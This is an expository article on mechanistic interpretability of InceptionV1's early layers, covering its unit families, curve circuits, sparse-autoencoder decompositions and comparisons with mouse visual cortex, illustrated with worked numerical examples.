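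### The five layers

About 85% of the 64 units in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the catalogue. Both kinds are less tidy than those in other networks. The team guessed that too little of the training signal reached the first layer. InceptionV1 predates both batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. A later version of the network with batch normalisation has cleaner first-layer filters, which is consistent with the guess but does not prove it.

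In conv2d1, some units respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Others detect colour contrast with more tolerance, respond to striped patterns with less preference for one orientation, or detect broader, lower-frequency patterns.

Simple shapes first appear in conv2d2, whose filters cover more than one position. About a quarter of its 192 units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, and one unit that detects a very tiny circle. In the synthesized images, the curves visibly consist of short Gabor segments. None of these units responds only to its preferred shape. For example, a line detector still responds moderately to a small curve that touches its line. Many other units respond to textures such as hatching, or to one colour surrounded by another. A handful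 respond to different textures on different sides of the receptive field.

Detectors for small circles, eye-like shapes, triangles and the absence of colour appear in mixed3a. The triangle detectors combine lines with lines shifted to one side. Later layers mostly seem to use them to detect several edges at once or, together with many other units, to find convex outlines. The name "triangle" describes what activates these units most strongly, which may not be their role in the network.

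The fifth layer, mixed3b, has the most varied units. Some detect object boundaries, fur, spirals, S-shapes or crude small heads, and others still respond to one colour surrounded by another. Many units fit no simple description. Some of these seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

### Edges with dark and light reversed

Because of the rectifier, the −1, 0, 1 filter misses an edge that is bright on the left, and detecting that edge takes a second filter with the opposite signs. In InceptionV1 and other image networks, Gabor filters almost always come in such pairs. A conv2d1 unit with a weight of 1 for each filter adds the two activations:

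| Patch | −1, 0, 1 filter | 1, 0, −1 filter | conv2d1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark on the left | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works only because of the rectifier. Without it, the second filter would give −30 whenever the first gave 30, and the sum would be zero for every picture.

Pooling could not have produced this result. For a single reversed edge, the −1, 0, 1 filter gives zero or less at every position, so the maximum cannot be positive. The insensitivity to which side of an edge is dark therefore comes from learned weights, which makes it evidence that the units resemble complex cells.

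Swapping dark and light changes the phase by half a cycle. A change of a quarter of a cycle is harder, because both filters of a pair can then give zero. Suppose a grating with phase φ gives 10 cos φ in one filter and −10 cos φ in its opposite. A second pair, offset by a quarter of a cycle, fills the gaps:

| Phase | First pair after the rectifier | Second pair after the rectifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
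| 0° | 10 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 |
| 45° | 7.1 and 0 | 7.1 and 0 | 14.1 |
| 90° | 0 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| 135° | 0 and 7.1 | 7.1 and 0 | 14.1 |
| 180° | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 |

The sum never falls to zero, but it varies by 41%. The energy model squares the outputs before adding them, so its sum is constant. Combining sine and cosine Gabor filters in quadrature pairs is a standard technique in computer vision, and the textbook chapter *Filter Banks* introduces it with a reminder of simple and complex cells. The real conv2d1 units are less regular than this example. They have positive weights for several Gabor filters of similar orientation, and the team describes them as only relatively insensitive to an edge's exact position.

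A network that contains units like these can still be sensitive to reversed contrast. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested individual units of trained networks with synthetic stimuli and concluded that standard networks do not reliably detect edges independently of colour. According to the paper, this partly explains why the networks do poorly on photographic negatives and on pictures with shifted colours. Cadena (2018) developed a visualization method to find which changes early units ignore, and reported that the range of these changes differed between the two networks compared.

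### Detecting the absence of colour

Up to conv2d2, colour-contrast units compare nearly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. From mixed3a onwards, many units compare a colour with the absence of colour, which requires a detector of black and white. Almost all of this detector's large weights are negative and come from units that respond to colours, so in logical terms it computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or colour 3 …)".

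Its inputs have already passed through a rectifier, so none of them is below zero, and negative weights alone could never give a positive sum. Something else has to keep the unit active when there is no colour, and a positive bias is the simplest possibility. With a bias of 10 and a weight of −1 for each of three colour units:

activation = max(0, 10 − *c*₁ − *c*₂ − *c*₃)

A grey patch activates none of the colour units, so the detector outputs 10. A faint red tint with *c*₁ = 3 lowers this to 7, and a strong red with *c*₁ = 12 turns the detector off. Two faint colours at 5 each also turn it off, because their effects add up. The detector is therefore a graded version of the logical rule.

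Such a unit could help recognise black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. The network also combines it with colour units to detect a border between a grey area and a coloured one. A later step combines these border detectors into units that detect a grey centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

### Fur and object boundaries

The fur detectors in mixed3b respond to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. They combine mixed3a units that respond to simpler fur-like patterns. A version with invented weights shows the principle. One input unit responds to hairs that fall to the left, another to hairs that fall to the right. In the left half of its field, the fur detector has a weight of 1 for left-falling hair and −1 for right-falling hair, and in the right half the signs are the other way round. Let each input unit give 10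 where its hair is present:

| Fur | Left half | Right half | Total | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the middle and falls outwards | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Falls to the left everywhere | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls inwards from both sides | −10 | −10 | −20 | 0 |

The first and third patches contain the same amounts of the same two kinds of hair, so the Gram matrix of the input units would be the same for both. The fur detector can distinguish them because its weights depend on position. So by the fifth layer, some units that look like texture detectors also depend on layout. The team thought this circuit was probably quite specific to ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

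The boundary detectors look like edge or curve detectors in their synthesized images, but they combine several cues that one object ends and another begins. The most important cue seems to come from mixed3a units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of an unfocused background. The detectors also use changes of colour. It mostly doesn't matter which side is blurred or which side has which colour.

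A network can tell an outline from a wrinkle this way. A wrinkle in an elephant's skin has the same skin on both sides, while the elephant's outline usually has skin on one side and something else on the other. The method can mistake a painted stripe for an outline, because the colour changes in the middle of the object, and it can miss the outline of a camouflaged animal, because the animal's texture is much the same as its background's.

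### Rotated and recoloured copies

Fur can part in any direction, and mixed3b has separate detectors for different directions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call such a family equivariant. The mathematical definition is:

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image, *f* gives the activations of the family, and *g* is a change such as a rotation. On the left, *g* rotates the image, and on the right it moves the activations from one unit to the next. Suppose four line detectors for 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° give 9, 4, 0 and 4. If the image turns by 45°, they give 4, 9, 4 and 0, the same numbers moved along by one unit.

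The range of orientations a family has to cover depends on the pattern. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors only need to cover 180 degrees, and some hatching patterns repeat after 90. Colour-contrast units vary in both orientation and hue, but turning a blue–yellow border by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping blue and yellow. Eight orientations and six hues make 48 combinations, but these form 24 identical pairs, so 24 units cover them all.

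Other copies differ in size or are mirror images of each other. Detectors for small circles usually occur in earlier layers than detectors for large ones. In the middle layers, sets of rotated copies become rarer and mirror-image pairs become more common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. This is probably because photographs show dogs facing left about as often as right, but rarely upside down.

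The copies also simplify the weights between layers. When a family is built from units without a preferred orientation, its members have the same pattern of weights at different angles. For example, the detectors for a border between grey and colour have positive weights for colour on one side and for its absence on the other, and this pattern is rotated by a different amount in each copy.

The opposite step removes the preference for orientation. Several green–purple contrast units, placed around a point so that green always faces inwards, excite a unit that detects a green centre with a purple surround. Early line-like detectors in a similar arrangement form a small circle detector if the lines run around the centre, or a detector for diverging lines if they point away from it.

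When one oriented family feeds another, the weights depend on the angle between the two units rather than on either angle alone:

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

*T* turns both units by the same amount. A horizontal line detector, for example, has positive weights for a colour change across the line, whatever the two colours, and negative weights for a colour change along it. Turning both the line and the colour changes by 90 degrees gives the weights of the vertical line detector. If both families had 16 orientations, there would be 256 pairs of units but only 16 different relative angles, so understanding those 16 cases would be enough to understand all the connections.

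Units that detect hue are connected in a similar way. In a circuit that Olah and colleagues picked for its clarity, units that detect one colour surrounded by its opposite excite units for the same hue in the next layer and inhibit units for slightly different hues. Their weights to units for very different hues are close to zero. The researchers warn that other colour units respond to a range of hues and have more complicated weights.

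To test whether these families were more than a way of describing the units, the team trained a network roughly like InceptionV1 whose design forced half the units to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. Its accuracy was "abysmal", because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained boundary, fur and curve detectors like those in the original, as well as detectors for small bulges in an outline. The rotated copies are not evidence, because the design guaranteed them, but it did not guarantee that the patterns would be boundaries and parted fur. The team had predicted this result, although they judged the resemblance by eye and both networks learned from ImageNet.

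Natural families are less regular than designed ones. Some are missing a rotated copy, and some units have slightly different connections from the rest of their family. Someone who studies one unit and assumes that the others match would miss these exceptions.

### What this means for DeepDream

The catalogue allows more specific predictions of what DeepDream adds at each layer. Amplifying conv2d0 should add short stripes and soft patches of opposing colours. Amplifying conv2d1 should produce edges equally well from light-to-dark and dark-to-light borders in the photograph. Amplifying conv2d2 should fill the picture with longer lines, hatching and small bends.

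From mixed3a onwards, the pictures are likely to contain dots, rings, and patches that lose their colour next to patches that gain it, because mixed3a has detectors for all of these. Example code for Lucid uses the nickname "pointilist" for one mixed3a unit and associates a mixed3b unit with brush strokes. Mixed3b adds families for spirals, fur and continuous contours. Some of its curve-detecting units also respond weakly to short lines that cross the curve at right angles, an effect that *Curve Detectors* calls combing. This could explain some of the fringes along contours in the pictures.

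Equivariant families also supply the range of orientations that allows the strokes to follow lines in the photograph.

The layer in the cloud example, inception_3b/5x5_reduce, condenses the output of mixed3a, so its strokes should reflect combinations of mixed3a features such as curves, small circles and textures. The boundary and fur detectors of mixed3b do not exist at that point. DeepDream and the catalogue also used different copies of the network, so the families are a better guide to DeepDream's pictures than any particular unit.

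### Whether the families are real

The team asked whether the families are natural clusters or just a convenient way for people to sort the units. The two main groups in the first layer split between AlexNet's two processors, which is evidence for natural clusters that does not depend on human sorting. *Branch Specialization* describes this split as the earliest known case of separate branches of a network taking on different kinds of feature.

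*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) studied how units vary instead of where the borders between groups lie. Without using labels, its method finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a layer's activations, then visualizes points along each direction. It recovered the known dimensions of an artificial set of Gabor filters and the dimensions the researchers had expected in the first two layers of InceptionV1. This supports properties such as orientation as a natural way to order early units, but it is not evidence about the more elaborate families of mixed3b.

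Automatic labelling gives a much poorer match. MIT CSAIL compared the areas where a unit is active with areas that people had labelled in photographs. Of 96 first-layer units in an ImageNet network, only 13 matched any label, even though an overlap of 4% of the combined area was enough. One of these counted as a "sky" detector with an overlap of 6%. The labels named things, colours and textures, which describe edge filters poorly, so a failure to match may reflect the list of labels as much as the units. In mixed3b of InceptionV1, a similar procedure matched one unit most closely with cats, but the team concluded that the unit responded to whiskers pointing left.

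There is less evidence from other networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that a couple of low-level features recur in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and residual networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Entezari and Bair (2019) had independently found units in AlexNet that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas, using simple shapes that physiologists had already shown to monkeys. Their finding is stronger support for that one family because it came from a different method, but it doesn't cover the full catalogue.

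Later work suggests that single units may be the wrong thing to sort. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers and found that at least some units that had made no sense on their own contribute to understandable features. The catalogue therefore misses features spread over several units.

The other finding is that a family may be one concept that varies along several dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun decomposed the activations of more recent vision models into groups of several dimensions instead of single directions, and found that most concepts in those models are multidimensional. *Tree*, for example, varies in size, season and species. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) takes a similar view of how a language model tracks its position in a line of text. The researchers first found large families of features for the number of characters, then described them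 more simply as points along a continuous shape.

Neither study examined the early layers of InceptionV1, but its equivariant families fit this description well. Line detectors at a dozen angles could be a dozen samples of one feature that varies continuously with orientation. The number of units in a family would then reflect how finely the network samples the range of angles, and a missing copy would be a gap in the sampling rather than a missing feature.

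## 2020 to 2026: how networks detect curves and contours

Curve detectors are a good test of that idea because researchers have studied them more closely than any other family of units in InceptionV1. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined ten units in layer mixed3b that each respond to curves of one orientation. They chose curve detectors because these are only a modest step beyond the edge filters that most researchers accept as real, and because it is easy to draw a curve and measure a unit's response.

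### Synthesized images, photographs and drawings

Every image that the team optimized for one of these units contained a curve, even when they optimized several images at once and penalized similarity between them. The same test had revealed other patterns in the "dog's head" unit of mixed4a.

Such images only show what activates a unit most, so the team also sorted photographs by the response of unit 379. Before the rectifier, the unit's output averages about −200 and is above zero in only 11% of cases.

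| Value before the rectifier | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthesized image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, interrupted or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines, pictures without arcs, some curves turned by about 45° |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45° |

Many of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied each mixed3a activation by its weight to the curve unit to get its contribution, then synthesized an image from the contributions. The image showed the curves in the photograph. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the unit's activations, and his labels matched the activations well. Some pictures he had labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves, which he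 had trouble spotting partly because hours of looking at curves had left him with afterimages.

Each unit's tuning curve for orientation was roughly bell-shaped, and as one unit's response fell, the next one's rose. With this overlap, amplifying mixed3b in DeepDream can continue a stroke around a bend.

With drawings, the team could vary orientation and radius separately. The strongest responses to drawn curves were up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, but they responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to gentle ones. An arc 40 pixels long turns through 57° if its radius is 40 pixels and through 29° if its radius is 80, so a tighter arc contains more directions that can match the unit.

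### Responses that do not fit

A curve unit also responds weakly to a straight edge at the right angle, and to a corner if either arm lines up with part of the curve. To test whether the unit responds to roundness as well as rough direction, the team drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from a corner into an arc. The maximum response rose at every step, so roundness matters.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that these units detect curves consistently. Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve sometimes changed a unit's response by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in the Gabor-like units of conv2d1, so it is not specific to curve detectors.

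Strong responses are also rare, and most photographs that activate unit 379 do so only weakly. To measure how much the strong responses matter, the team multiplied each activation by its frequency. For example, an activation of 300 at 0.1% of positions adds as much to the unit's average output as an activation of 3 at 10% of positions. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy pictures. That is a lot to attribute to mistakes, although hidden curves do explain some of it.

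Curve units respond weakly to short lines across the curve, an effect called combing. It also occurs in networks trained on photographs of places, and a cell from macaque V4 shows a hint of it. The researchers did not favour any one explanation. The lines might match wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or the response might be a side effect of how the network builds curve units.

Oddly for a family of rotated copies, the ten units also leave gaps in the range of orientations, and some "double curve" units, which respond to two quite different orientations, partly fill them.

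### Building a curve from short lines

Olah and colleagues use the word circuit for a set of features and the weights that connect them. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the circuit behind the curve units. Gabor filters feed early line-like units, which feed line detectors and small curve detectors, and these feed the larger curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights for shorter segments that follow the direction of the shape it detects.

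A simplified unit for an arch, the top of a circle, shows the principle. It receives input from line detectors at three places. On the left it has a weight of 1 for a rising line and −1 for a falling one. In the middle it has a weight of 1 for a horizontal line. On the right it has 1 for a falling line and −1 for a rising one. Each line detector gives 10 for its own line and 0 for the others:

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
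|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Horizontal line | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rising straight line | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Bowl (the arch turned by 180°) | −10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Like the real units, this one responds weakly to a straight line and has its lowest value for a curve that bends the opposite way. Without the negative weights, the bowl would score 10, because its middle is horizontal too. The real curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, which the 2020 team called an echo. In mixed3b the echoes are gone. Stronger inhibition from opposing lines could remove them.

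To test their understanding, the researchers built a curve detector by hand. Olah wrote a short program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units in five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. This was manageable because each family of units repeats the same weights at different angles. In *Curve Circuits*, the artificial units respond to drawn curves roughly as InceptionV1's own units do, across a range of orientations and radii.

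Unlike the natural units, the artificial version could not handle varied colours and textures. Its success therefore shows that assembling curves from lines is enough to detect them in clean drawings, but it doesn't explain the weights that make the natural units work on photographs.

### When one unit responds to unrelated things

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. The double curve units are a mild example. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units.

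Suppose a layer has four units and six features to represent. Each feature can activate a different pair of units:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active units | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

Unit 1 responds to A, B and C, which may have nothing in common, and no unit represents only A. If only one feature is present, the two active units identify it. But if A and F occur together, all four units are active, as they also are when B and E occur together. The arrangement therefore works only if few features are present at the same position.

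A catalogue of single units can miss features in this way, because even a complete list of what unit 1 responds to would not show that A and B are separate features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations. It takes the list *x* of a layer's activations at one position and rebuilds it from learned features:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) × *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, meaning how much it contributes to each unit, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly the feature is present, and *b* is a constant. To find *f*ᵢ(*x*), the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias and applies a rectifier. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise:

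|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) × |*d*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of image patches. Because the penalty multiplies *f*ᵢ by the length |*d*ᵢ|, it cannot be reduced just by making *f*ᵢ small and *d*ᵢ long. Olshausen and Field searched for the coefficients of each patch separately, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one pass.

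In the example with four units, activations of 10 in units 1 and 2 could come from feature A alone or from two features that each correspond to one unit. With directions of length 1, A needs a strength of 14.1, while the other two need 10 each, or 20 in total. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so A is preferred because its lower total strength gives a smaller penalty.

A low λ allows the autoencoder to combine several features where one would be enough, and a high λ makes it ignore weak features.

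### Curve features in the gaps

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the same five early layers that Olah's team had catalogued. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as there were units to decompose, and trained on about five billion samples. Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often, because large parts of many photographs are plain background that barely activates the network.

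For the two mixed layers, Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which contains most of the known curve units. Gorton then measured how the learned features responded to drawn curves like those in the 2020 study. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to orientations in the gaps, which no unit preferred. Combinations of units therefore carried information about those orientations.

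One double curve unit, number 359 in mixed3b, separated mainly into three features. Two each responded to one curve orientation, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double feature fell, and the maximum activations of the two single features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

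The method also separated units that do not detect curves into simpler features. It split unit 44 in conv2d1, which the catalogue had left unclassified, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. It split a mixed3b unit for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton presented these as examples in a very early report, not as a systematic survey, so it is unclear how many units separate this neatly.

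Analysing one branch at a time was a limitation, because an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so this limitation affects conclusions about them less than conclusions about other features.

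Later layers show the same partial sorting. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) examined the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The paper's autoencoders keep the 32 largest feature activations at each position and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features without a penalty term. This, together with using the same weights for encoding and decoding, leaves fewer "dead" features that never activate.

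In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch contained features for complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b it contained features for animals in particular positions or orientations, and by mixed4d and mixed4e many features were specific to a species or breed. Colour features in mixed4d instead drew heavily on a 1×1 branch. This makes sense because a colour, unlike a shape, can be detected without comparing neighbouring positions. Bozoukov selected examples rather than classifying every feature, so this is only evidence of a tendency.

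### One block for every orientation

Filling the gaps makes the family of curve detectors more complete, but their number is still arbitrary, because a larger autoencoder might divide the same range of orientations into more features.

The autoencoder's objective encourages this. Suppose a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. Describing the point exactly takes two directions, and the penalty counts both. If the autoencoder instead uses ten directions, 36° apart, the nearest one is never more than 18° from the point, so it alone captures at least cos² 18°, or 90%, of the squared length. This approximation incurs a smaller penalty, so the autoencoder can divide a continuous circle into slices and activate one or two at a time.

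In June 2026, Fel and colleagues published a method that can keep the circle whole. It learns blocks of directions instead of single ones:

*x̂* = Σ *z*₉ *D*₉, summed over the active blocks *g*

*D*₉ holds the directions of block *g*, which are at right angles to one another, and *z*₉ lists the coordinates along them, which can be positive or negative. The method computes the length |*z*₉| for every block, keeps a fixed number of blocks with the greatest lengths, and sets the coordinates of the others to zero. An active block can use all its coordinates without counting further toward this limit. The length indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which version of it. The energy model of a complex cell also combines several coordinates into one strength, but it discards them.

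Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, on average, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Because the data followed the method's assumptions, the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold in InceptionV1.

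In InceptionV1, researchers allowed each block 16 dimensions and showed the network drawn curves at every orientation. One block stayed active for all of them. To see how it represented orientation, the researchers split its output into Fourier modes, which are components that repeat a whole number of times as the curve makes one full turn.

Each mode corresponds to a point moving around a circle. In the first mode, the point goes round once while the drawn curve turns through 360°. In the second it goes round twice, and in the third three times. For a curve at angle θ, the points are at θ, 2θ and 3θ:

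| Orientation of the curve | First circle | Second circle | Third circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
| 150° | 150° | 300° | 90° |
| 210° | 210° | 60° | 270° |
| 270° | 270° | 180° | 90° |

Each orientation has its own position on the first circle. On the second, 30° and 210° share a position, because turning the curve by 180° moves the point by 2 × 180° = 360°, a full circle. An arch and a bowl therefore share a position, but a curve turned by 90° from either has a different one. On the third circle, orientations that are 120° apart, such as 30°, 150° and 270°, share a position.

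These modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. The three circles together specify an orientation more precisely than the first alone, because a small change in orientation moves the point three times as far around the third circle as around the first.

Fel and colleagues relate the second mode to the families of units that repeat after 180°. But a line looks the same after a 180° rotation, which already explains the repetition in line detectors. The second mode fits the echoes in the earlier curve units better.

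### How strong is the evidence for a continuous code?

Fourier modes can describe any repeating signal, including noise, so finding a second and third mode is not enough. Fel and colleagues therefore created a baseline. They kept only the first mode of the network's response to the drawn curves, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives each mode's share of the variance:

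| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Baseline with noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger than in the baseline and are already present in the network's response. This rules out noise and the block itself as the source.

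The baseline does not rule out a more ordinary source, which is a set of separate units with bell-shaped tuning curves. If all the tuning curves have the same width σ, in radians, and differ only in where they peak, then the variance in mode *k* is proportional to:

exp(−*k*²σ²)

For a σ of 20° (0.35 radians), the first four modes have shares of 43%, 30%, 16% and 7%. These shares are close to those of the network's actual response, although 20° is just a width that fits well. Narrow tuning curves always produce higher modes, because a single slow wave cannot form a narrow peak. So the modes are real, but they are not evidence that the network uses a special code beyond the overlapping curve units that Cammarata and colleagues had already described.

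The measurements also come from drawn curves, whereas curves in photographs are often faint or broken. They show what information the block contains, but not whether later layers use it as a single continuous quantity. Fel and colleagues changed blocks directly in SDXL, an image-generating network. For example, moving within a block for pretzels changed the pretzel in the picture. They did not try anything similar with curves in InceptionV1.

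Whether InceptionV1 has "a curve detector for 30 degrees" thus depends partly on the method, because three methods can describe the same activations differently. Examining units one by one gives ten detectors with gaps between them, a sparse autoencoder gives more detectors with smaller gaps, and a block gives one feature with a continuous range of orientations.

The network's design does not answer the question either. The rectifier acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to treat units as real divisions, but the next layer applies its weights to all of them together, so it can use any combination. A more direct test would be to change the block's coordinates to those of a curve turned by 30°. If later units for circles and spirals then responded as if the curve in the picture had turned, the continuous description would match something the network uses.

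## 2021 to 2026: detectors of frequency change, in networks and in mouse cortex

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe a family of 15 units in mixed3a that they would not have expected to find. These units respond to fine texture on one side of the receptive field and smooth or blurred content on the other, and they seem mainly to support the boundary detectors of mixed3b. Curve units were less surprising, because physiologists had already found cells in the cortex that respond to curves.

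Unexpected units test whether networks resemble brains better than expected ones do, because researchers who already know what the cortex contains can look for the same thing in a network and overlook whatever doesn't match. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that discovering an unknown feature in a network and then finding it in an animal would be extremely strong evidence that different visual systems learn the same features. Some neuroscientists had told them that detectors of frequency change might be such a feature.

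### Fine on one side, coarse on the other

When Schubert and colleagues optimized images to activate these units, one side of each image always had a higher spatial frequency than the other, even in sets of deliberately varied images. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed a sharp object, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. But the unit also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and to the lettering of a watermark. It therefore detects a change of frequency, whether or not an object ends there.

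The researchers then drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, and varied both the angle of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees. Line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after a half turn. A half turn of these patterns swaps the high-frequency and low-frequency sides, so a different unit detects the rotated pattern.

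### Two factors in the weights

To find out how the network builds these units, Schubert and colleagues examined the weights leading to them from the 192 units of conv2d2, multiplied along the path through the reduction filters. For a unit that detects a change from left to right, most of the strong weights came from two groups of conv2d2 units. One group had positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the other had the reverse. The same two groups turned up for every unit in the family.

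A factorization confirmed this. If *W*ᵢₚ is the combined weight from conv2d2 unit *i* at position *p*, then:

*W*ᵢₚ ≈ *h*ᵢ × *s*ₚ + *l*ᵢ × *t*ₚ

The numbers *h*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are never negative and measure how strongly unit *i* belongs to each group. The numbers *s*ₚ and *t*ₚ describe the spatial layout and can have either sign. A detector with a 3 by 3 layout has 9 × 192 = 1,728 combined weights, which the factorization replaces with 402 numbers. Of these, 384 are group memberships shared by the whole family, so only the 18 layout numbers depend on the detector's orientation.

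Schubert and colleagues tested the two groups with patterns of a single frequency. The *h* group responded to fine patterns and the *l* group to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. The two layouts were close to mirror images, with *t* positive where *s* was negative. A simplified detector has *s* = 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and *t* the other way round. Let each group give 10 wherever its kind of pattern is present:

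| Left side | Right side | From the fine group | From the coarse group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The calculation ignores the rectifiers between the layers, which the researchers concede is not a great approximation. InceptionV1's architecture may also have helped produce the factors, because a 1 by 1 reduction followed by a 3 by 3 filter already separates the choice of units from their layout, much as the factorization does. However, the researchers found similar factors in networks without that step, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

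Eight of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest connections to this family help to detect boundaries. Some mixed3b units also have strong negative weights for a frequency change in a particular direction. These weights reduce a unit's response when a surface ends where it should continue in the shape the unit detects.

### The same family in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50. In these networks, as in InceptionV1, the units were 29% to 33% of the way through the layers. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet also had a few candidates.

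The agreement in depth is less striking than it sounds, because AlexNet has so few layers that the next one would be more than ten percentage points deeper. The networks also all learned from photographs, and photographers often blur the background on purpose. That could explain why the family recurs, even if there is no deeper reason for a visual system to have it. Mouse cortex is a more independent comparison.

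### A digital twin of the mouse's cells

To synthesize an image for a network unit, researchers compute how each pixel affects the unit's activation. They cannot do this for a living cell, so they fit a network to the cell's recorded responses and use this "digital twin" instead. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, applied what they called "DeepDream-like techniques" to a network fitted to V1 cells in monkeys. In the same year, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed the synthesized images to the animals, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. Their procedure has four steps:

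1. Show an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each, and record the activity of thousands of V1 cells through a microscope. Repeat 100 of the photographs ten times to measure how reliable each cell is.
2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict the responses. All cells share three convolutional layers, but each has its own weights for combining the outputs. Other parts of the network allow for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.
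3. Start from noise and change the pixels to increase the predicted response of one cell, as in feature visualization.
4. On a later day, find the same cell again and show the mouse the image.

The preferred images of 150 cells in each of five mice often contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots or curved strokes. Neither standard model of V1 predicts this. In the simple-cell model, the best image is the cell's own Gabor pattern, and in the energy model of a complex cell, it is a Gabor pattern of any phase.

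In one mouse, Walker and colleagues compared each cell's synthesized image with the best Gabor pattern they could find for it, and with the best patch from 5,000 new photographs:

| Comparison image | Cells that preferred the synthesized image | Clear preference for the synthesized image | Clear preference for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gabor pattern | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |

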